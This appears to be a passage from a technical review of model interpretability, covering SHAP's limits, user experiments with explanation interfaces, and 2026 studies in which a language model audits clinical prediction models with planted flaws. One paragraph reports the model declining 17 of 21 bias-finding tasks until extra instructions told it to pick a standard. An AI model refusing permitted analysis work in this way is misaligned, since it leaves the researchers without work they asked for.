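SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among all the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley approach described earlier. For each subset of features, the calculation uses the actual values of the features in the subset and fills in the rest with values from the data. An older version retrained the model for every subset, which for 25 features means over 33 million models. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that averaging one model's output avoids this retraining. Calculating exact values still involves every subset, so programs estimate them from a sample.

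The example with x and z shows that SHAP discards the distinction between an interaction and two separate effects. For an item with x = 0.5 and z = 1, the model returns 0.5, and the average prediction is 0. Revealing either feature alone leaves the average at 0, so whichever is revealed second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. An additive model that returns 0.5x + 0.25 when z is 1, and 0.5x − 0.25 when z is 0, also gives each feature 0.25 for this item.

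| | Model with the interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x = 0.5, z = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value for x | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value for z | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prediction if x rises to 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prediction if z changes to 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The explanations are identical, but the models respond differently to the same edits.

Some tools combine many such explanations. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) clusters the explanations of all the items in a data set so that users can look for groups whose predictions have similar reasons. Any ambiguity in the individual explanations carries over to the groups, so a cluster could contain items whose predictions respond differently to the same change.

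### What attributions cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity extends to every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method gives values that add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A linear method treats each feature of an additive model as if it were the only one.

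Suppose three models each predict a score from glucose alone, patients' values are spread evenly from 80 to 160 mg/dL, and one patient has a value of 120. Over this range, model A's score rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7, model B's falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.3, and model C's is always 0.5. All three give this patient 0.5, which is also each model's average prediction across patients, so the SHAP value for glucose is 0 in each case. A user cannot tell from this value whether lowering the patient's glucose would reduce the score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

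The theorem extends this to any patient. For any behaviour near the patient and any SHAP value for a feature, some model has both, because changing a model's predictions for distant patients shifts the average without affecting its predictions nearby. A user with only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who studied clinical trials and read Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

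The proof assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, which is realistic for a neural network. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight data sets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple derivatives, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments included no tree ensembles, for which the results might differ.

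A SHAP value still correctly describes how a prediction differs from the average, but it is a mistake to read it as a forecast of what an edit would do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model many times. Suppose the score never changes faster than the feature does, and a user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can move the score by 1%. By their formula, testing five random values would detect this effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. This amounts to drawing a short piece of the patient's ICE curve. Answering the same question for ten features changing together takes about 20,000 queries, and the number of queries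 grows exponentially with the number of features.

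## Experiments and interviews with people who use the interfaces

Experiments can count failures as well as successes, whereas the case reports give no count of the users who found nothing. Researchers show different groups different displays of the same model, then ask questions that have a right answer.

### The admissions experiment

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues compared white-box and black-box displays of a linear model that sorts applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. They generated 100 applicants from a public university's published statistics, classified each one by hand and trained the model on the results. Each applicant has 15 attributes, including test scores and grades.

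The team designed four interfaces. The white-box versions show a bar of coloured segments, one for each attribute, which add up to the applicant's total. Marks on the bar show where the decision changes. The black-box versions show only the applicant's attributes and the decision. In the interactive versions, users can change any attribute and see the new decision, so they can use the black-box interactive version to probe the model. In the static versions, they can only browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group received only a list of the attributes.

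Cheng and colleagues recruited 202 participants online and randomly assigned them to the five groups. After three failed an attention check, 199 remained. Each participant answered 12 questions. Four asked which change would most improve an applicant's chances, and five asked for the algorithm's decision on an applicant or for the strongest of three applicants. Most people would say that better grades help, whether or not they understood the algorithm, so the other three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, which participants could not judge by common sense.

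| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Gain over control | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | | 4.8 |
| Black-box static | 5.18 | 0.55 (not significant) | 5.9 |
| White-box static | 5.97 | 1.34 | 7.5 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.94 | 2.31 | 10.0 |
| White-box interactive | 7.50 | 2.87 | 11.9 |

According to the paper's text, all four interfaces improved understanding, but its table of results does not mark the gain from the static black-box interface as significant, so the twenty examples of past decisions in that interface may have taught people little or nothing.

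Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes to the time people spent, and that showing the model's workings added 1.09 correct answers. These figures are probably a little high. They start from a baseline of 4.88 correct answers, which lies between the control group's 4.63 and the black-box static group's 5.18, so the calculation seems to have merged the two groups. Comparing the four interfaces directly gives a gain of 1.5 to 1.8 answers for interaction and 0.6 to 0.8 for showing the workings. Interaction still had the larger effect, and people who could probe the model without seeing its workings outscored those who saw a static picture of them.

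Part of the benefit may come from the extra time participants spent. With every interface, they gained between 0.4 and 0.5 correct answers over the control group for each extra minute. Editing may have helped mainly by keeping people engaged for longer, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from what they learned from the edits themselves.

Participants also seem to have had access to the interface during the quiz. If so, people with an interactive version could have entered the applicant from a question and read off the decision. Their scores would then measure how well they used the tool more than what they had learned.

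Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not match their scores. Interaction raised the ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while showing the workings improved scores but had no detectable effect on the ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people less confident by exposing complexity that the black-box versions hid. Participants with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than those without, but the interfaces helped both groups to a similar extent.

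### What a linear model leaves out

The white-box interface worked in this experiment because the model was linear. The model's workings consist of 15 weights, and a single bar can show how they combine for one applicant. The workings of the hospital's random forest cannot be charted this way. A similar bar drawn from SHAP values would summarise the forest's predictions, with the ambiguities described earlier, rather than show its workings. Showing the workings is therefore likely to help less with a complex model, or to be impossible.

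The black-box interface would look the same for a random forest, but people might learn less from it. In a linear model, ten more points on a test add the same amount to every applicant's total, so a user who sees the effect on one applicant knows it for all of them. If features interact, as they can in a forest, the same edit may affect another applicant differently.

Probing might do somewhat better with the hospital's model than it did in the experiment. The black-box versions displayed only which of the four decisions the algorithm had reached, so many edits would have produced no visible change. The hospital's model returns a score, so a doctor who lowers a patient's glucose sees even a small drop in that score.

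Even with the bar chart and the freedom to edit, participants got more than a third of the questions wrong on a linear model, apparently because fifteen attributes were hard to keep track of.

### A second test of interaction

Zhou, Sheng and Howley (2020) found no such benefit in *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm*. Teaching software uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. BKT updates the estimate after every answer, using the probabilities that the student already knew the skill, learned it from a practice question, guessed correctly, or slipped.

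Zhou and colleagues explained the method in an online tutorial, in which coloured liquids fill a beaker as the estimate of mastery rises. One group used an interactive version and the other a static one. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or left questions blank, 88 participants remained. The researchers compared each person's score on a final test with the score predicted from a preliminary probability test.

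The interactive version made no significant difference overall. Once the analysis included education, the static version did better (p = 0.03), but the groups compared were very small. For example, six people with a high-school education used the interactive tutorial and five used the static one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the most extreme differences to the small sample.

This result conflicts with the admissions experiment less than it seems to. Both tutorials taught how the algorithm works inside, so neither group was probing a black box. The static tutorial also replaced the interactive parts with a few sentences covering the same ideas, whereas the static admissions interfaces only let people browse a fixed set of applicants. Reading a point that fits into a sentence may work as well as discovering it, but someone has to investigate an unfamiliar model before anyone can write that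 sentence.

### Predicting a model and steering it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let every participant edit inputs and tested what explanations add. Their models label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants would have few preconceptions about how the models do it. One model was a logistic regression on single words, with 87.8% accuracy. The other was BERT, a neural network for language, with 89.8% accuracy.

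The 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to reword the text so that the model became less confident, without changing what the reviewer had said about the hotel. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not make up a complaint about rude staff. The model's confidence updated as they typed. During training, some groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. A test review without highlights followed every second training review, so that people would not forget what they had learned.

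None of the explanations made people better at guessing the model's answer. For BERT, the group without explanations guessed correctly 57.1% of the time, and the other groups scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. Random guessing would give 50%. Participants saw the model's response to about 225 texts on average, but could hardly predict it. The logistic regression was no easier to predict, at 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with its word weights. A linear model is simple in form, but people cannot keep track of weights for thousands of words.

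In the test phase, participants who had trained without explanations reversed BERT's answer on 12.4% of reviews. Those who had trained with LIME did so on 7.7% and those who had trained with integrated gradients on 13.6%, and neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations. Participants who had trained with a surrogate for the whole model did best, at 31.6%. Arora and colleagues built this surrogate by training a linear model to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 more hotel reviews. During training, participants saw the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each answer, along with highlights based on its weights.

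The surrogate needed only BERT's predictions, so this is a success for a black-box method. It is also some evidence against the strongest form of Rudin's objection to surrogates, because people learned from this one which words to change even though it disagreed with BERT on about 12% of the reviews. LIME also fits a surrogate, but only around one review at a time, and a list of words that matter across all reviews was more useful on the next review.

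For the logistic regression, people who had trained with the real word weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 percentage points in the test, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. The difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text but only at the 10% level according to its table, so the evidence is weak.

Because every group could edit, the study does not measure the value of editing, and it had only about 25 people in each group. Arora and colleagues think that predicting the answer may be too demanding a test, since people can learn a few associations without knowing how they combine. Similarly, a doctor at the hospital might learn from probing that lower glucose usually reduces the score without being able to predict a new patient's score.

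### Visible workings and missed mistakes

The largest experiments in this area tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues ran four of them for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants in total. (This is not the Goldstein who proposed ICE curves.) Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

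The study varied only how the model was presented. Some people saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw a box with hidden contents. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

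In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

| Version of the model | Average error in guessing its prediction |
|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 |

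Seeing the weights helped people a great deal when there were two, but with eight they did slightly worse than people who saw no weights. Cheng and colleagues found that showing 15 attributes helped, but their interface added up the contributions in a chart, whereas here people had to do the arithmetic themselves.

The last two apartments in the test had odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced these apartments far too high. Goldstein and colleagues had expected people who could see that weight to notice the problem. But for the three-bathroom apartment, the two groups with hidden weights corrected the model more. Their average estimates were $1.36 million and $1.25 million, compared with $1.48 million and $1.38 million for the groups with visible weights.

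A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same pattern. The difference disappeared in a third, in which people estimated the price of every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. They also thought that people's earlier guesses about the model's prediction had raised their own estimates.

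They tested this in a fourth experiment by removing the guessing step and warning half the participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, the average estimate was $1.43 million for people who saw the weights and $1.32 million for those who did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

The harm from visible workings is therefore real but avoidable, and it depends on how people encounter the model. But the participants were laypeople in short sessions, and Goldstein and colleagues did not record how participants reasoned. People in the black-box groups could not change an apartment's details to see how the model's prediction changed, so the study compares visible workings with no explanation at all. Someone who could remove two bathrooms and see the predicted price fall by $700,000 might have caught the mistake sooner, or might have been just as distracted.

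### How data scientists read the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census records. The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into the data or the questions.

One problem resembles the glucose valley in Prospector. Kaur and colleagues replaced the recorded age with the average, 38, for 10% of the people with high incomes, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model learned to associate an age of exactly 38 with high income, which produced a spike in its plot for age.

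Six participants used an additive model, which displays its own curves, and five used SHAP plots of an ensemble of trees. The researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything wrong. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%, but it is clearly not close to 100%. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems. One person noticed that three categories of employer were the same category under different names.

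They were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant remarked on the spike at 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked the averages and took their agreement with the plot as confirmation, but they were bound to agree because they came from the same altered data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same models and plots, and asked what the axes represented. For the plots of single features, 1.9% of participants described the vertical axis accurately and another 7.5% partly accurately. A further 43% more or less repeated the axis title, and almost half misunderstood the axis. The survey took about 44 minutes, so some of those who repeated the title may have been in a hurry, but haste is a less likely explanation for the wrong answers.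 A common wrong answer was that the axis showed the model's prediction. On a SHAP plot, it shows the feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

Half of the participants saw scrambled explanations that made the least important features look the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants did, but rated it about as ready for use. Few people in either half voiced a specific suspicion. People with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the plots more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

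Participants read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, with more confidence and less mental effort. The study compared two particular software packages, so the difference may reflect the design of the charts as much as the methods behind them. Neither package displayed partial dependence or ICE curves, which plot the prediction itself and might be less confusing. But the spike at age 38 would look much the same on a partial dependence plot, and at least one participant saw the spike and accepted it.

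### What practitioners want from a display

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut* to prompt professional data scientists to think aloud about how they interpret models. It displays the curves of an additive model, a chart that adds up the contributions to one item's prediction, and a table of the data. Users can move the cursor along a curve to see what the prediction would be at another value. Gamut is not strictly a black-box tool, because the curves are the model's own parts, but using it is similar to probing a model with Prospector.

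Twelve data scientists each spent 90 minutes with the interface and explored two models, on subjects such as house prices or heart disease. All of them answered the researchers' prepared questions. They regularly asked what would happen if a feature changed, to answer questions and to check that the model behaved sensibly. They used the search for similar items only a couple of times each. When the researchers asked about the value of interaction, the participants could not think of a way to answer the questions without it, although printed curves were then the usual way to study such models.

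The less experienced participants preferred explanations of single items, and the more experienced ones used the curves more. The most expert switched between the two. One noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a chart added up to a sizeable part of the prediction, so looking only at the top few features would have been misleading.

Besides checking models, participants said they used them to learn about their data and to explain findings to managers. One used a model's explanations to persuade colleagues to collect better data. Several pointed out that different audiences need different amounts of detail.

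Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields including banking, health care and transport. They distinguish people who build a model, people who look for its faults and people who use its results. These people interpret the model while they plan, build and deploy it together, and much of this work consists of comparing their understanding of it. For example, a project manager may expect a feature to matter when the data scientist has found it useless, and they have to work out who is mistaken.

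The experiments did not test how people discuss a display, because each participant worked alone. Explaining the glucose valley and the drip in the emergency department took knowledge of the hospital, so a display that two people can discuss may be more useful than their separate test scores suggest. The interviews cannot confirm this, because Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals and chose people who already had experience with interpretability. Such a sample shows what kinds of work exist, but not how common they are or how often they succeed.

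### Trust and understanding

Developers often offer explanations to increase trust. In the admissions experiment, the interfaces improved participants' understanding of the algorithm but not their trust in it, which did not differ significantly among the five groups. Participants' comments suggest that this was partly because some were uneasy about a machine making such a decision, and others thought it would miss exceptional cases. One wanted to be able to argue for a place in an interview. Understanding the algorithm better would not resolve these objections. A few participants distrusted the algorithm because of the unnamed attributes, which the researchers had added only for the quiz.

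People's stated trust in a model can differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely. The difference in reported confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

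For the third experiment, Goldstein and colleagues used a measure called the *weight of advice*. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate, it is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. Showing people the model's weights made no significant difference to this measure either. People also didn't follow the advice more closely when the researchers attributed it to a human expert.

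In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber asked 80 people to predict students' grades, then revise their predictions after receiving advice. The advice came from a linear model that people could read, from a random forest alone, or from a random forest with one of two LIME-based explanations. Advice improved predictions in every group, and participants did not rely more on the readable model. But that model was less accurate, with an average error of 4.64 points on a 20-point scale against 2.90 for the forest, and the researchers told participants about the errors. These larger errors may have offset any trust people gained from being able to read the model, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of readability.

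More trust in the model would not always be an improvement. People would have made smaller errors on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price, but on the unusual apartment with a known sale price, people who had no model did better than people who had one. People need to trust the model in the cases where it is right, and an average trust rating cannot measure whether they do.

Trust also depends on the result a person receives. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by René Kizilcec on an essay-grading system. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system equally, however much it disclosed. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they received a moderate amount of explanation. A fuller account of how the grades were adjusted did not increase their trust any more than a minimal one.

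### Where the experiments and the interviews disagree

The data scientists who used Gamut considered interaction indispensable, and the admissions experiment supports their view. People seem to learn from editing inputs when a model has a modest number of named features and they want to know the effect of a particular change. But free text allows too many possible edits, and most participants in the hotel review study learned little without a list of words to try. This is a guess based on a few very different studies, and no single experiment has varied the number of features while letting people edit.

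Everyone who used Gamut succeeded, but Kaur and colleagues observed failures. The difference is probably due to the questions. Gamut users had to find something that the tool could display, such as the effect of a feature on a price, whereas people answering the census questions had to doubt what they saw. Hohman and colleagues noticed that their own participants were also eager to explain a pattern before checking that it was correct. The interviews and experiments agree on this weakness more than on anything else, and it applies equally to visible weights, additive curves and SHAP plots.

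Positive comments in interviews are also weak evidence that a display works, because people can misjudge their own understanding. Participants in the admissions experiment who saw the model's workings scored higher but did not feel that they understood more, while the data scientists felt that they understood plots they had misread. This also applies to the user research on the What-If Tool and the study of seven practitioners who tried PDPilot, since neither had a comparison group.

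The experiments mostly tested members of the public for 20 to 90 minutes, on models they had no stake in. None gave doctors a curve from a complex medical model and compared their decisions with those of doctors given only the score. A professional who uses the same model for a year may learn how it tends to behave, or may stop checking it.

The apartment experiments suggest an easy precaution, having people write down their own estimate before they see the model's. Kaur and colleagues likewise argue that tools should make users slow down and reason, because people tend to judge a polished chart quickly. In the hospital, a doctor could sketch the glucose curve that medical knowledge predicts before looking at the model's. If the model's curve had a valley at the average value and the sketch did not, the valley would be much harder to explain away.

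## Tests with planted flaws: does access to the weights add anything?

Kaur and colleagues could count the people who noticed the false spike at age 38 because they had planted it. Usually nobody knows which faults a model has, so an inspector who reports nothing may have missed a fault or may have examined a sound model. A *planted-flaw* test removes this uncertainty. Researchers damage copies of a model in known ways, mix them with undamaged models and hide the list of flaws from the inspector. They then count the flaws the inspector finds and the false alarms on the undamaged models.

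In several tests from 2026, the inspector is a large language model that writes short programs to send items to the model under test and analyse the scores. These programs can compare thousands of scores in a second, so the tests measure how much information a model's inputs and outputs contain, not whether a doctor looking at a plot would notice the same flaw.

### Twenty-four damaged stroke models

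*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) uses records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each record has 25 features from the day the patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. Liu and Yang trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they used a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. The eight models had nearly equal AUCs on later patients, from 0.789 to 0.794, so a readable model would have been about as accurate as the others.

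They planted each flaw by changing a model's *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 0.34 has odds of 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, and log-odds of −0.66. Lowering the log-odds by 1.0 reduces the risk to 0.16. Every one of the eight models had three damaged copies, one for each kind of flaw:

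- **An underestimated group.** The log-odds fall by 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. These groups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients.
- **A reversed effect.** A known risk factor works backwards. If x₀ is the same patient without the factor, the damaged model returns f(x) − 2[f(x) − f(x₀)]. A factor that raised the log-odds by 0.5 now lowers them by 0.5.
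- **A false step.** The log-odds jump up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

The eight intact models brought the total to 32. The inspector was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. Its only tool ran code it wrote, which could request the audited model's log-odds for any items. It could not access the weights, the files or the patients' records. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules and the list of flaws before the first audit. Afterwards they searched the record of every tool call and found no attempt to look inside a model in the black-box audits. The instructions did not mention planted flaws, although the answer format named the same three kinds of problem. Each model had three separate audits, which took a median of 16 minutes.

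### An accurate description with 128 terms

Each audit had to produce a surrogate, written as a sum of simple terms. Liu and Yang measured how accurately it reproduced the model's log-odds with *R²*, which is 1 minus the sum of the surrogate's squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between the log-odds and their average. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the average scores 0.

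Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 on the later patients, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's 42-term surrogate. The average error was 0.126 in log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 34% into about 37%. The neural networks were the hardest to copy, with a mean R² of 0.941.

The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which were products of two features. The additive model in the pneumonia project had 56 terms, each with its own graph, and even those take a reviewer some time to go through. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not understand such a surrogate at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less faithful to the model. A program can test the long version against the model, but a doctor gains little from reading it.

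A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss the flaw, so detection needs its own test. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2 across patients, and a surrogate copies the model perfectly except that it misses a drop of 1.0 in the log-odds for 6% of patients. Its mean squared error is 0.06, so its R² is 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97.

### Finding the flaws

Astra reported the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of damaged models (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest reversal, in which a factor's average effect of 0.29 changed sign. The other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, Astra listed the planted flaw first among the problems it reported.

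Liu and Yang also wrote a script that audits a model by queries alone, without a language model. It finds false steps by looking for jumps in each partial dependence curve. It finds reversals by checking whether any factor on a list of established risk factors lowers the risk on average. It finds underestimated groups by searching combinations of up to three conditions. The script found all 24 flaws.

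The comparison favours the script, because the people who wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for. Even so, an early version found no planted groups in a trial run, and they had to improve its search before the audits began. Astra received no search procedure or list of risk factors, but the answer format specified the kinds of problem to report, and most of the flaws were large. Nobody has yet shown that it would do as well with a small flaw of a kind it had not been told to report, and that is where a general inspector would be most useful.

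### Long lists of small problems

Astra also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. In the 96 black-box audits it reported 1,132 problems, 81% of them steps. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these by program. They had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did.

To pass, a reported step had to change the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25, which would move a risk of 34% to about 40%. Many reports described something smaller or something that affected only certain patients. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang therefore sorted the failures:

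| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| In the model as described, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports were therefore accurate, but the effects they described were too small to matter. Gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines produce step-shaped predictions by design, and Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for them, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

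The audits listed an average of 17.3 problems for undamaged models and 10.0 for damaged ones. Of the 24 audits of undamaged models, 21 reported at least one problem, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6. A hospital does not know in advance whether its model is damaged, so it could not rely on the first problem without testing it. A program can run that test with only more queries, before a person reads the list.

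### Relationships that did not hold in later patients

The audits also had to list any relationship in the model that went against medical expectations. Like Breiman's work with his court records, this uses a model to learn about the world. Liu and Yang tested each relationship on patients who joined the trial from April 1995, after the training period. They added it to a logistic regression with all 25 features and counted it as holding if its effect was in the stated direction and the 95% interval excluded zero.

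For comparison, they made three lists of candidates. The first came from scanning the training data with ordinary regressions, the second contained the interactions with the highest H statistics in the models, and the third contained random pairs of features. They then repeated the test with only the candidates that also held in the training data.

| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on the training data |
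|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Highest H statistics | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The two methods performed about equally in the right-hand column, which is the fairer comparison because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang counted each surviving relationship once per outcome, 16 of Astra's 19 were also on the scan's list. Astra's own estimates of which relationships would hold were only weakly informative.

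Some of the relationships that failed may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. But all 17 established relationships held, so the test could detect strong ones. The most likely explanation for most of the failures is that flexible models learn chance patterns in their training data, and an accurate description of the model includes those patterns.

Comparing several models does not always expose their flaws. In the companion study *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients, so they knew the formula behind every outcome. Three networks trained on resamples of the same patients all contained a negative interaction between two laboratory values, although the formula had none. Comparing models fitted to the same data, as some researchers recommend, can therefore confirm an error that the data or the training method produces every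 time, so new patients provide a stronger test.

### Weights or computation

For the two undamaged neural networks in the stroke study, Liu and Yang repeated the audits with the weights loaded into Astra's tool. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. The comparison was small, with three audits of each network under each condition, and it covered only the accuracy of the surrogates.

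In the more thorough companion study, Liu and Yang simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained neural networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. In some networks they planted a relationship with made-up laboratory values, so that medical knowledge could not help anyone find it. The relationship was either a threshold, above which risk rose with one value, or an interaction, where risk rose only when two values were both high. Other networks had no planted relationship.

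Astra worked under three conditions. It received the weights as text with no tools, or a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only predictions. With the weights as text, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights, but it became unreliable at 3,457:

| Access to the 3,457-weight networks | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered | R² for the interaction network |
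|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
| Calculator with the weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.92 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.92 |

The amount of arithmetic explains the difference. One prediction from such a network takes about 3,500 multiplications, so a curve with 20 points takes about 70,000. A computer does this instantly, but a language model without tools has to write out or approximate each step. In the failed attempts, Astra calculated the slope of the risk for one typical patient and extended it in a straight line, which misses thresholds and interactions.

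Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts with either calculator, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without a planted relationship. On each network, Astra got the same result with predictions alone as with the weights.

Liu and Yang then trained a network on biased records. They lowered the recorded death rate among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.60 too low, which made its predicted odds about a fifth of the correct value. Using a calculator, Astra found the group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. On a network trained on unbiased records, it raised one false alarm, in an attempt with the weights. A script that tried every combination of up to three conditions and an age limit found the group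 in under a second, but it set the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. With the instruction "Answer the user's request" and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a bias. It argued, correctly, that "too low" has no meaning without a standard of comparison. Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable standard and continue, after which it attempted all 24 such tasks. An evaluation that counted the refusals as failures to find the flaw would have underestimated what Astra could do.

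### Reading weights directly

The interest in reading weights without tools comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple video game and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that a person could do the same. Each input to these networks represents one square of the board and has a label such as "agent". Three lines of code turn the first layer of weights into a heatmap in which the paddle appears as a row along the bottom.

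Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed the original result and then trained networks on three games of their own. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time. But its description wrongly had the player catching moles by stepping on them, when the network hits them by choosing to stay still. Giving the network a board with the player on a mole and checking which action it chose would probably have corrected this mistake.

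Where the inputs have no such layout, language models rely more on memory. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the 13,586 weights of networks that play Atari games from the console's memory. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, partly by recalling which memory address holds which object. In another test, Kundu padded four networks to a common size, which happened to be the normal network size for the game LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, although only one of the networks had learned that game.

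The same weakness appeared with larger networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But it mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed rearranged the outputs of a network trained on a famous image collection, Claude still identified which outputs belonged together but named them as if they were in the collection's usual order. All nine pairs that it interpreted were wrong.

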